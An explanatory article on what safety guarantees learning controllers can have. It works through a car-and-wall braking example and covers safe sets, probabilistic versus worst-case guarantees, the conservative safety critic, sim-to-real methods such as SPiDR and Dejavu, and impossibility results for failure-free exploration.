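# Guaranteeing zero failures in controllers that learn: what can be proved, and why complex machines remain out of reach

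## What it means to guarantee no failures while learning

A learning controller is a rule that picks a machine's commands from its measurements and that changes as data come in, either before the machine enters service or while it runs. Engineers have put such controllers on drones, robot arms and walking robots. Researchers in safe learning study whether anyone can prove in advance that such a machine will never crash, fall or overheat, even while its controller still performs poorly. The answer depends largely on what the proof claims, because researchers use the word "safe" for guarantees ranging from few crashes on average to no crash ever under stated conditions.

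The vocabulary comes from control theory. The state of a machine is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment. For a car driving straight at a wall two numbers are enough, its distance from the wall and its speed. A command is whatever the controller can set, here the brake and the accelerator. The dynamics are the law that gives the next state from the present state, the command and any disturbance, such as a gust or a patch of wet leaves. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write this law as

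xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

where k counts time steps, x is the state, u the command and w the disturbance. A controller (machine-learning researchers call it a policy) is then a function π that turns the state into a command, uₖ = π(xₖ).

Reinforcement learning is a way of finding π by trial and error. The designer defines a reward, a score for each step, and an algorithm tries commands, records the scores and adjusts the controller to raise the total. "Model-free" reinforcement learning requires no knowledge of f, which is a large part of its appeal but also the reason it has no safety guarantee of its own. In their overview of method families, Schoellig and colleagues list its guarantees as "none intrinsic". *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with the example of a car that is rewarded for driving fast and may well learn to drive fast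 and hit things.

A failure during learning often hardly matters. A robot arm that drops a foam block can pick it up and try again. But if the arm is holding a glass, Zhao and colleagues point out, releasing it once in the wrong place ends the task for good. A failure can also end the learning itself. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) observe in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* that a four-legged robot that falls while learning to run may be too damaged for further trials. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, name planetary exploration and medical treatment as extreme cases, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) adds emergency control of grid voltage and the temperature and pressure limits of chemical reactors. In all of these cases, good performance later cannot undo the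 loss. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) therefore defines safety strictly, as freedom from conditions that would lead to an unacceptable loss in a worst-case environment, whether the loss is a life, a machine or the mission.

### A car, a wall and two roads

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it at up to 8 m/s². A car with speed v and maximum braking a stops in v²/(2a) at best, which here is 400/16 = 25 m.

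Suppose the car is 20 m from the wall. It hasn't hit anything, so it would pass a check for collisions alone. But even with the brakes fully on, it will hit the wall about 1.4 seconds later at 8.9 m/s. No controller can prevent this, because the car needed to start braking earlier.

Two different sets of states are at work here. The failure set, F, contains the states that the machine must never enter: for this car, every state in which it is at the wall and still moving. The safe set, S, contains the states from which some sequence of allowed commands avoids F forever. With d for the distance to the wall,

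S = all (d, v) with d ≥ v²/(2a).

At 20 m from the wall the highest safe speed is 17.9 m/s, so the car doing 20 m/s is in the gap between the two sets. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) describes the states in this gap as ones that have not failed yet but from which failure can no longer be avoided. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) illustrates the boundary with trajectories under maximal braking, which trace a "braking parabola", the curve d = v²/(2a).

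S is useful because it is forward invariant, which means that a system that starts in S never leaves it. For the car, the proof uses the spare distance, m = d − v²/(2a). Under full braking, d and the stopping distance v²/(2a) both shrink at the rate v, so m stays constant until the car stops. If m starts at zero or more, it therefore never becomes negative.

Strictly, a set is forward invariant for a machine running a particular controller. Before a controller is chosen, the corresponding property is control invariance, which means that from every state in the set, at least one allowed command keeps the machine in the set. The safe set is the largest control-invariant set of non-failed states, also called the maximal safe set or the viability kernel.

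On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the same car needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. A car 40 m from the wall at that speed was comfortably safe on the first road but will crash on this one, even though its state and controller are the same. The safe set depends on the dynamics, so a controller that is wrong about the dynamics will also be wrong about which states are safe.

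The controller may also fail to detect the problem in time. If it assumes the car can brake at 8 m/s² when the road allows only 4, and brakes fully from 40 m away, it initially calculates that the car will stop 15 m short of the wall. That margin shrinks by half a metre for every metre travelled, so for the first 30 m of braking the controller calculates that the car is inside the safe set. The margin turns negative only in the last 10 m, and the car hits the wall at 8.9 m/s. A learning controller is in this position more or less by definition, since it would have less to learn if it knew its dynamics exactly.

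### Five promises of different strength

The loosest promise in common use limits an average. Give every step a cost c, for instance 1 if the car is in the failure set and 0 otherwise, and require

E[ Σ c(xₖ, uₖ) ] ≤ B

where E is the average over many runs, the sum covers one run and B is a budget. This is an expected-cost constraint. Let each drive end at its first crash: with B = 0.01 the car may hit the wall on one drive in a hundred, and with B = 1 it may hit the wall every time. The formula is popular for a practical reason that Wachi and colleagues give: it has the same structure as the total reward, so algorithms built for rewards carry over. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, such a budget does not guarantee safety on individual runs. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, put it on the lowest of their three levels of safety,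 the one at which a method merely encourages a machine to respect its limits.

Despite that ranking, a budget far below 1 on a plain count of failures does cap the probability of failing, because the probability of ever entering the failure set is at most the expected number of steps spent there. The budget is a looser constraint when it is larger, or when it applies to graded costs, where a string of near misses can count as much as a collision.

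A per-step probability constraint drops the average and bounds the risk at each moment:

P(xₖ ∉ F) ≥ 1 − δ, for each k separately.

Take δ = 0.001 and a controller that makes ten decisions a second, renewing the promise each time from wherever the car then is. A one-minute drive has 600 steps, and the permitted risk compounds to 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, criticised earlier work on this ground. They argued that the weakness is worst when nobody knows beforehand how long the task will take, and they bounded the joint probability over the whole run instead:

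P(xₖ ∉ F for every k) ≥ 1 − δ.

The same 0.001 now covers the entire drive, so the car may hit the wall on one drive in a thousand. Most results called high-probability guarantees have this form, and it matters how much "the whole run" includes in each. If learning takes a thousand drives, the permitted chance of at least one crash is 63 per cent when δ covers each drive separately and 0.1 per cent when it covers all of them together. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) claims safety throughout the learning process, under regularity conditions on the dynamics.

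Sometimes one probability sits inside another. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with high probability every intermediate controller violates its constraint by no more than a small amount, which depends on how good the estimates are. But the constraint may itself read "collides in at most a fraction δ of runs". With δ at 1 per cent, a learner that updates its controller 1,000 times and makes 100 runs for each update could collide about 1,000 times with the guarantee perfectly intact. (They moved controllers from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, and a simulated collision breaks nothing. They also state that their practical version does not meet some of the assumptions of the theory.)

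Setting δ to zero gives the probability-one guarantee, which mathematicians express with the words "almost surely":

P(xₖ ∉ F for every k) = 1.

Guaranteeing no failures means that the probability of the car crashing is zero. Whether any controller can achieve this depends on how the designer models chance. Suppose the available braking follows a bell curve with a mean of 8 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1. At 50 m from the wall, the chance that the road gives less than the necessary 4 m/s² is about 1 in 30,000. More distance reduces this chance but never to zero, because a bell curve has no lower limit. Lew and colleagues call zero probability of failure infeasible under such unbounded distributions. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, note that over unlimited time a system with unbounded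 disturbances leaves any bounded set with probability 1, because a disturbance large enough to push it out in a single step eventually occurs.

The strongest promise does without probability:

xₖ ∉ F for every k, every disturbance w in W and every law f in M

where W and M are the disturbances and the dynamics that the designer has decided to allow for. This is the worst-case guarantee. If M contains every road with braking between 4 and 8 m/s², the car must keep 50 m at 20 m/s, and then it does not hit the wall on any of those roads, however unlucky the draw. It pays for this on the dry road, where it keeps twice the gap it needs. On ice that allows 2 m/s² it would need 100 m. Ice lies outside M, so there the guarantee is void.

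### Safe in the end, or safe all along

Each of these promises can cover either of two periods. A learning algorithm produces a sequence of controllers π₁, π₂, …, πₙ. Zhao and colleagues distinguish safety after convergence, which requires only the last controller to respect the limits, from safety during training, which requires every controller to do so. A car that hits forty walls before learning the 25 m rule meets only the first requirement. That may be acceptable to a manufacturer with a good simulator, although the real car's safety then depends on how closely the simulated brakes and road match the real ones. For a machine that has to learn in the real world, only safety during training is useful. Standard reinforcement learning, in its usual formulations, meets neither requirement, as Mestres and colleagues point out.

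Zhao and colleagues divide methods that aim for safety during training into two groups. Methods in the first group fix a set of safe controllers in advance and return the learner to that set whenever it leaves, which requires a lot of prior knowledge. Methods in the second group start with one controller known to be safe and enlarge the permitted set only when the data justify it. They require less prior knowledge but explore cautiously, where exploring means trying commands whose results are not yet known.

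The car can follow the second route. It starts from the pessimistic figure of 4 m/s² and keeps a gap of 50 m. Then, with 200 m of empty road ahead, it brakes as hard as it can and measures 8 m/s². After enough such tests it may shorten its gap towards 25 m, without ever having risked hitting the wall. This is possible only because the car began with a true lower limit on its braking. A learner that receives no information except a signal when it has failed must fail a few times, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge of their own setting. The grip must also stay the same between the test and the wall, or the measurement does not justify a shorter gap.

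### What an absolute guarantee rests on

Without a lower limit on braking, the stopping distance v²/(2a) grows without bound as a approaches zero, so for any distance, some road is too slippery for the car to stop within it. A guarantee covering every conceivable road could hold only if the car never moved, and even a parked car can slide on a hill. A guarantee can therefore be absolute only under stated assumptions. Brunke and colleagues make the general point that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the formal statement of the problem. This is no reason to dismiss guarantees, but a claim of zero failures is only as good as its list of assumptions, and a complete list has five parts.

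The guarantee depends first on what the failure set includes. The proof above covers hitting the wall, but a lorry behind could still hit the car if it makes an emergency stop. For a racing car, *Safety with Agency* (2025) includes both leaving the track and touching another vehicle in the failure set. It treats that set and the limits on the commands as core parts of a declared operating domain, a kind of social contract among operator, public and policymakers about when the robot has to be safe.

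The machine must also start somewhere safe. Lew and colleagues assume that their robot starts in a set of states where a known, simple controller can keep it forever, despite any disturbance they allow. The car meets this condition if it starts at rest. Without a safe start, no theorem can guarantee safety. If the car starts at 20 m/s with only 20 m to stop, for example, no controller can be guaranteed to stop it in time.

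The guarantee also depends on bounds on the dynamics and the disturbances, the sets M and W. These are usually the most important assumptions, because they describe the physical world and mathematics cannot check them. Someone must have measured the road, for example, or at least be willing to take responsibility for the bounds. Where people accept a small probability of failure instead, as aviation does with its numerical targets, the assumed distribution of the disturbances needs the same support.

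The fourth part is trustworthy sensing, which is easy to forget because so many proofs assume that the controller knows the state. Brunke and colleagues, for example, take measurements of the state as given and don't address how to estimate it. In the car example, a range sensor that reads up to 1 m too long adds 1 m to the necessary gap, and a delay of a tenth of a second adds another 2 m, so the gap grows from 50 m to 53 m. A longer gap can make up for errors of known size, but not for a camera that occasionally fails to detect the wall at all, because that error has no limit.

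Last, the proof has to cover unlimited time. A controller that checks only one second ahead will accept a car that is 24 m from the wall at 20 m/s, because the car travels 16 m in a second of full braking on the good road. Even there, it hits the wall during the next second. Forward invariance solves this problem by induction. The machine starts in S, and from every state in S the controller has a command that keeps the machine in S at the next step, whatever the allowed disturbance does. Proving this for one step is enough, because the same argument applies to every later step.

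## Learning that tolerates some failures: the conservative safety critic

The braking proof for the car assumes a lower limit on its grip. Bharadhwaj and colleagues asked how much safety a learner can have without any such limit. Their method, presented in 2021 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, starts with no model of the machine, no backup controller and no list of dangerous states. After every step the learner receives a 1 if the machine has failed catastrophically and a 0 if it hasn't. A failure ends the episode (one attempt at the task), so each episode has at most one failure, and the average number of failures per episode equals the probability that an episode ends in failure. Zero failures is unattainable under these conditions, so the method sets a limit χ on that probability and tries to keep every controller produced during training under it, including the bad early ones.

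### A pessimistic estimate and a price on failure

The method relies on a safety critic, a neural network Q(x, u) that estimates the probability that the machine will eventually fail if it executes command u in state x. Ordinary training adjusts the critic's estimate at each step towards a target, which is 1 if the machine has just failed and otherwise the critic's own estimate for the next state. The critic has little data on commands that the learner has hardly tried, so its estimates for them are unreliable. If an estimate is too low, the controller may execute a dangerous command.

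Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore made the critic pessimistic. They took conservative Q-learning, a 2020 method that deliberately underestimates rewards when learning from recorded data, and reversed its sign so that it overestimates failures. Training minimises

α · ( average Q over recorded commands − average Q over the controller's own commands ) + ½ · (consistency error)²

The term in brackets raises the estimated chance of failure for commands that the current controller would choose and lowers it for commands already in the data. These effects cancel where the two groups coincide, but the estimate rises where the controller departs from what the machine has tried. The weight α sets the size of this increase.

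The critic then screens commands before the machine moves. The controller draws a command at random from its current distribution, and the machine executes it only if Q(x, u) is at most a threshold

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V̂)

where V̂ is the failure rate measured in the previous round of episodes and γ is the discount factor, which gives later events less weight. With their settings of γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, a round without failures gives a threshold of 0.0003. A round in which 3 per cent of episodes failed gives a threshold of zero, and practically no command can pass. The controller redraws up to 100 times, and if nothing passes, the machine executes the lowest-scoring command of the lot. So the screen never actually stops the machine. That is reasonable for a robot already in mid-fall, which has no safe command left, but it also means that an unsafe-looking command goes through whenever the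 alternatives look worse.

Two more mechanisms affect the updates. First, each update may change the controller only a little, because failure data collected with one controller are poor evidence about a controller that behaves very differently. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new command distributions, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, must stay below δ = 0.01 on average. (This δ is a step size, not a probability.) Second, a multiplier λ penalises predicted failures. The learner maximises reward minus λ times the amount by which the predicted failure rate exceeds χ. The multiplier rises while the predicted rate is above χ and falls once it is below.

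Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel published in 2017, also limits the size of each update and caps an expected cost. But it replaces the cap with a straight-line approximation around the current controller and enforces that approximation exactly. It also assumes a graded cost that is available to the learner at every step, such as how far a robot has strayed into a hazard. Bharadhwaj and colleagues don't make this approximation and work with the critic's overestimate instead, which lets them use a yes-or-no signal.

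### What the bound contains

Their main theorem bounds the probability V_new that the controller fails in an episode after an update:

V_new ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − ω, where the designer picks ω.

The first term is the limit itself. The second, ζ, covers sampling error, because the old controller's measured failure rate may by chance be lower than its true rate. It shrinks as the number of samples N grows and increases as ω gets smaller. (The theorem divides by N, although a later proof in the same paper uses the more usual √N.) Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates. It is subtracted because a learner that relies on an inflated estimate has kept to a stricter limit than necessary.

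The last term accounts for the change from the old controller to the new one. It grows with the permitted step δ and with ε_C, the largest change in failure probability from following the new controller instead of the old one for one step, taken over all states.

With the published experimental settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 · ε_C. An ε_C of 0.001 adds 1.4 to the bound, and a bound above 1 on a probability contains no information. Only the overestimate Δ can offset this, and to do so it must be at least 14 times ε_C. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate ε_C before the update, and that the only ceiling they can be sure of is 2. With that ceiling, Δ would have to exceed 28, but it can't be more than 2 because it is an average error in differences between probabilities. At these settings, the theorem therefore certifies a 3 per cent failure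 rate only if ε_C happens to be small.

Making the critic more pessimistic doesn't secure the guarantee in practice either. A critic that greatly overestimates the risk of failure rejects every command, so the algorithm would keep redrawing forever. The researchers therefore capped the redraws at 100 and accept that the guarantee fails early in training, while the critic is still wrong.

A further theorem concerns the total number of failures over the whole of learning. If the limit χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the updates, then after T samples the total is at most of the order of

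√( number of states × number of commands × T )

Four times as much experience brings at most about twice as many failures, so the failure rate per sample falls towards zero, but the permitted total keeps growing. If the limit is exactly 1/√t and each update uses one episode, the limits for the first 10,000 episodes add up to about 200 failures, and those for the first million to about 2,000. The result also requires a finite number of states and commands, because the bound depends on how many there are, whereas a robot arm's joint angles vary continuously. The proof also drops the Δ and ε_C terms from the sum, which is valid only when the overestimate outweighs the risk added by the update, a condition shown above to be hard to meet.

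### Five tasks and a threshold of zero

All five experiments took place in simulation. In two of them, a robot had to cross a maze with traps. It was a point-like robot in one and a small car in the other. Each had a health counter that started at 25 and dropped by one for every step spent in a trap, and reaching zero counted as failure. The car task came from Safety Gym, a collection of simulated navigation tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019 and that researchers still use to compare methods. In two other experiments, a Franka Panda arm pushed a block across a table. Failure meant toppling the block in one task and pushing it over a boundary in the other. In the fifth, a four-legged Laikago robot had to walk without falling. Because this task was hard, every method started from a controller that could already stand.

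Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and each result covers four random seeds. Every method in the main comparison used a limit of 0.03, although the caption of the corresponding appendix figure gives 0.05.

The conservative critic cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. Constrained policy optimisation and a rival critic built from an ensemble of networks also got close to zero failures per episode eventually, but the conservative critic got there much sooner. For a real robot, how soon failures drop matters more than the final rate, because the falls that break it come early in training.

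Bharadhwaj and colleagues then set the limit to zero, and the simulated machines still failed quite a few times. They give two explanations. The first is that early in training the critic is a poorly fitted network, and the theory has no precise way to account for its errors. The second is that the method bounds the probability of failure, which in practice keeps the number of failures limited but above zero. Better networks could partly fix the first problem, but a critic trained without any examples of falls has no data from which to learn what comes before one.

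In the car task, failures dropped significantly when the learner also received 1,000 recorded steps, each labelled by hand as inside or outside a trap. These labels are a small amount of the kind of prior knowledge that the method was designed to do without.

### Three per cent, many times over

Suppose the method works perfectly and every episode carries a 3 per cent chance of failure, independently of the others. The chance of n episodes in a row without a failure is 0.97ⁿ, which falls below one half at 23 episodes and is 4.8 per cent at 100. A training run of 10,000 episodes, which is modest for reinforcement learning, would have about 300 failures.

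The calculation also runs backwards. To be 99 per cent sure of no failure at all in 10,000 episodes, the failure probability p per episode has to satisfy

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≥ 0.99

which gives a p of about one in a million. That is 30,000 times stricter than 0.03. It is also more or less impossible to check by trying: even with no failures, it takes about three million episodes to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million.

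Shrinking the limit as learning proceeds helps only if the limit shrinks fast enough. If the risks of successive episodes add up to a finite total, the chance of never failing can stay above zero. Limits that shrink like 1/√t have an infinite total, so a learner that takes the full permitted risk in every episode will eventually fail with probability 1.

### Zero violation of an average

Some theoretical results sound stronger than this one. Several recent papers on *constrained Markov decision processes*, which are learning problems with a constraint on expected cost, claim "zero constraint violation" throughout learning. This means that the expected cost stays within its limit, but individual failures can still occur.

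Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with high probability every policy their algorithm executes has zero violation. They study learners with several competing rewards, but the safety part is the same with one. A policy counts as a violation only when its expected cost exceeds the limit, so a car that is allowed 0.03 collisions per episode can collide 300 times in 10,000 episodes without one. Mestres and colleagues give the same type of guarantee. Their stepwise version limits the cost at individual steps, but that cost is also an expectation over runs.

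The proofs do not allow the designer to set the limit to zero. Li and colleagues assume that the learner starts with a known policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and costs are never negative, so the limit must be greater than zero. The gap between that policy's expected cost and the limit lets the algorithm risk unfamiliar commands. Their example of a suitable starting policy is a conservative rule-based driving controller. If the learner knows the policy but not its costs, it can estimate them cautiously and the guarantee still holds. If it knows neither, some violation is unavoidable in their analysis, though the total stays constant however long learning continues.

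The guarantee is still an improvement on methods with a multiplier like λ. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the multiplier needs time to adjust, and that the policy may break its limit until it has. Their own setting is the training of language models on human judgments, where "cost" means harmful answers, but the mechanism carries over. They add to the reward the logarithm of the remaining margin, which falls towards minus infinity as the margin approaches zero, and they keep each update small enough that it can't cross the boundary. Even the slightly altered policies that the algorithm tries only to estimate a gradient have to stay within the limit. In their experiments the margin stayed positive throughout, while a multiplier method crossed the boundary repeatedly but came closer to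 the best achievable reward.

But again, only an average over answers stays within the limit, and a known starting policy must again satisfy the limit with a margin. "Zero violation" can therefore mean either that the average does not exceed the permitted level or that the system never enters the failure set, and the proofs in this line of work establish the first.

### Failing in the simulator instead

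An obvious solution is to let the learner have its 300 failures, or even 300,000, in a simulator and put only the finished controller on the machine. Much of practical robot learning works this way, and it keeps the failures during training off the machine. The remaining problem is the mismatch between the simulator and the machine.

Safety rates in simulation and reality sometimes match closely. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot ran 500 trials in a laboratory laid out like its simulation, with a controller trained to limit the average of its worst outcomes. The share of safe runs was 99.1 per cent in simulation and 99.2 per cent in reality, even though sensor noise and delays cut the share of successful runs from 98.3 to 90.0 per cent. Because the simulated failure rate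 carried over too, about four of the 500 real runs were unsafe. At that rate, the chance of 100 safe runs in a row is 45 per cent.

The simulator can also be a poor match for the real machine. The usual precaution is domain randomisation, which trains the controller on many copies of the simulator with different friction, masses and so on, in the hope that the real machine resembles one of them. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested controllers trained this way on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The controllers had kept to their cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real machines.

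SPiDR starts from an inequality that makes the gap explicit:

real cost ≤ simulated cost + average of [ γL/(1 − γ) ] · D

Here D is the distance between the next state the simulator predicts and the one the real machine would reach. If outcomes are random, D is the distance between the two distributions of next states. L is the maximum rate at which the expected future cost can change as the state changes. The factor 1/(1 − γ) accounts for small errors accumulating over many steps.

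As an invented example, if γ = 0.99 and the expected cost changes by at most 0.1 for every metre the robot is displaced, the correction is 9.9 times D. A prediction error of 3 mm per step then uses up almost all of a budget of 0.03.

If the designer knew the largest possible D for each state and command, SPiDR would add the whole correction to the cost during training. As and colleagues prove that any controller that meets the limit on this inflated cost also meets the original limit on the real machine. The simulator can be inaccurate, provided the designer knows the model error bound, which is a limit on how far the true dynamics can differ from the model used in the proof.

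L and D are generally unknown beforehand, and estimating them takes data from the real system, which As and colleagues acknowledge. SPiDR therefore uses a stand-in. It runs several randomised simulators from the same state and command, then multiplies the variance of their predicted next states by a constant λ (a different λ from the one above). The researchers prove that this is enough if the mismatch is bounded and λ is suitably large.

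However, the variance measures how far the simulators are from each other, and it can be small when all of them are far from reality. If every simulated road allows between 7 and 8 m/s² of braking and the real one allows 4, the variance will be small even though the real car hits the wall. Leaving a physical effect out of the simulator is worse, because randising the simulator's parameters cannot produce any variance from that effect. As and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in works best when the real machine is close to the simulated ones.

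On hardware, SPiDR kept to its cost limit on both machines. The Go1 completed all of its trials without falling, whereas with a controller from an earlier robust method, RAMU, it completed 12 per cent and fell in the rest. Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. That is enough to distinguish SPiDR from RAMU but far too few to assess rare failures, because ten trials without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

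Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that a guarantee like SPiDR's applies to the training procedure and doesn't certify the particular controller about to be switched on. Their method, Dejavu, tests that controller without running it, using recorded runs from an older controller that already operates the real machine safely. It weights each recorded cost by the probability that the new controller would have chosen the recorded commands, divided by the probability that the old one did. Averaged over many runs, the weighted costs equal what the new controller would incur on the real machine.

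Dejavu then calculates an upper confidence limit on that average and switches to the new controller only if the upper limit is below the permitted cost. The guarantee holds however inaccurate the simulator is, because all the evidence comes from the real machine. A poor simulator produces candidates that need more data to pass, or never pass.

Dejavu also limits the total chance of wrongly approving an unsafe controller across all updates. If every test had the same chance of this mistake, enough updates would make one nearly certain. In its simplest form, the method instead gives test number k, counting from zero, a share 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) of a fixed lifetime allowance for that chance. The shares, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, add up to 1, so an allowance of 1 per cent covers an unlimited number of updates. The published version also passes on unused allowance from approved tests and reuses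 data after refusals to reduce the number of real runs needed.

The weights can grow quickly when the two controllers differ. In a state where the new controller picks a command nine times in ten and the old one three times in ten, the weight is 3. After ten such steps it is 3¹⁰, about 59,000, and a few runs dominate the average. So the new controller has to stay close to the old one, and the proof assumes a known upper limit on the weights. If the old controller never tries a command, its records contain no evidence about that command, and the method can't approve a controller that relies on it.

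In both Dejavu and SPiDR, a controller is safe if its expected cost is under a limit, so one that occasionally crashes the machine can still count as safe. Dejavu also can't start until a safe controller is already running on the real machine. Without one, the safety of a simulator-trained controller's first real run depends on the model error bound, which the simulator alone can't provide.

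## Why a learner without prior knowledge cannot avoid every failure

The conservative safety critic starts with no knowledge of its machine, and its theory permits more failures the longer it trains. A learner that knows just as little can sometimes keep its failures to a fixed number, however long it runs. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* for a row of slot machines, some of which can damage the player.

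### Ten slot machines

Each slot machine has its own probability of causing damage when the player pulls it, and a safe machine's probability is exactly zero. The player doesn't know these probabilities and only sees whether each pull causes damage. Castellano and colleagues propose an algorithm, the Flawless Inspector, that keeps a list of all machines that haven't caused damage yet. In each round, it picks a machine from the list to pull and removes that machine if it causes damage.

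Suppose there are ten machines, and three of them cause damage with probability 0.1. The inspector never strikes off a safe machine. An unsafe machine stays on the list until its first damage and then leaves it for good. As long as the inspector keeps trying everything on the list, it therefore suffers exactly three damage events. An unsafe machine takes 1/0.1 = 10 pulls on average to cause damage, so the inspector pulls unsafe machines at most 30 times on average. Castellano and colleagues call the number of these pulls the exposure and prove that

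expected exposure ≤ sum of 1/μ over all unsafe machines

where μ is a machine's damage probability.

If the inspector picks at random from its list, the first damage comes after 33 rounds on average, the next one 45 rounds later and the last one another 80 rounds after that, which makes 158 rounds in all. (The paper's general limit on this time comes to 170 rounds if its logarithm has base 2. With the natural logarithm it would be 127, which is less than the true average.)

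Exposure to unsafe machines stays finite because one damage event proves a machine unsafe. But when a player looks for the best-paying machine, the total loss from pulling inferior machines keeps growing, because two machines can pay almost the same and take many pulls to tell apart. The advantage of finite exposure depends on a tolerance of zero. If the player accepts machines that cause damage in up to 5 per cent of pulls, a single event no longer proves a machine unacceptable. The player then needs a statistical test, which sometimes discards a good machine.

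But the three damage events still occur, and Castellano and colleagues concede that a method without a model cannot avoid unsafe events during training. Three failures may be acceptable if each one only scratches a gripper, but probably not if each one crashes a drone.

The inspector also never knows when it has finished, because a machine that hasn't caused damage yet may have a very low probability of doing so. Knowing when to stop requires a lower limit on the damage probability of unsafe machines, which can't be learned from the pulls.

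### Two buildings that look the same

A better algorithm wouldn't help, as the example of a delivery robot shows. The robot knows a 60 m route around a hall. A 20 m shortcut crosses a floor panel that nobody has ever driven on. Buildings A and B are identical except that the panel holds in A, while in B it gives way and the robot falls into the basement.

Until the robot first drives onto the panel, it records the same measurements in both buildings. Its controller chooses commands from those measurements, perhaps with some randomness, so the probability that it drives onto the panel is the same in both. The robot falls if it does so in building B, so guaranteeing that it never fails there requires this probability to be zero. It then never takes the short cut in building A either, and drives 40 m further than necessary on every trip there. Even 10,000 trips along the long route don't help,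 because they would produce the same measurements in both buildings.

The argument applies to any state and any untried command, unless the designer's prior knowledge rules out a fatal outcome. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster".

The robot can avoid every failure by keeping to the long route. It can still learn, for example, which of two corridors is faster at lunchtime, because it already knows that both are safe. But it can't be guaranteed both to avoid every failure and to find the best route. It also needs at least one behaviour that it knows to be safe, because otherwise even its first command risks a failure. Doing nothing isn't always safe, since a drone in the air will usually crash if it does nothing.

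Prior knowledge helps by excluding building B. A load rating for the panel would exclude it, just as the lower limit on braking excluded the slippery roads for the car. If a surveyor instead says that one panel in a million gives way, the robot may cross, but its safety is guaranteed only with high probability.

For a promise of zero failures the robot doesn't need to know how likely each outcome is, only which outcomes are possible. This follows from a formula in Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*. They study learners that may suffer at most a fixed amount of damage in any run, with zero as the strictest case. The smallest budget that makes command u safe in state x is

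k(x, u) = max over possible next states x′ of [ damage(x, u, x′) + min over u′ of k(x′, u′) ]

where "damage" is 1 if the step can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum assumes the worst next state, and the minimum assumes the best command afterwards. If no damage is allowed, the controller may use only commands with k = 0. The transition probabilities enter the formula only through whether they are zero, so a one-in-a-million chance of damage counts in full. Castellano and colleagues show that a learner can work out these budgets if it has a suitable approximation of the transition probabilities, which the robot in front of the panel doesn't have.

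### An agent that has to try everything

The delivery robot gives up the short cut to stay safe. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines agents with the opposite priority, which must become optimal in any environment they are placed in.

Such an agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and never restarts. It is "asymptotically optimal" if its expected future reward approaches the best still attainable from its current position. This must happen with probability 1 in every environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate. The standard permits accidents, because an agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal once it does as well as possible from there.

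The theorem of Cohen and colleagues also assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. They call this assumption No Heaven. Under it, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", which the researchers use to mean so restricted that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried.

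Their proof again compares two environments, but this time the hidden outcome is a paradise. Suppose the agent keeps coming across floor panels of a certain kind but only ever drives onto them 99 times. Now imagine an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the hundredth crossing, then pays the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it never makes the hundredth crossing in the imagined environment either. It keeps passing up the maximum reward there, so it isn't asymptotically optimal in that environment. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep crossing such panels, without limit.

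The same reasoning applies to every other computable course of action in every situation that keeps recurring. If each crossing has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, an agent that keeps crossing indefinitely will be destroyed with probability 1.

How much this matters for a real robot depends on what its designer can rule out. The theorem sets no time limit, so the destruction may come long after the robot has been retired. It also applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment, including ones where the hundredth panel leads to a very large reward, and few engineers would require that. Cohen and colleagues conclude that safe exploration needs a different formal goal. That seems right to me given the theorem's scope, because optimality in every computable environment is the wrong requirement for a machine that can break.

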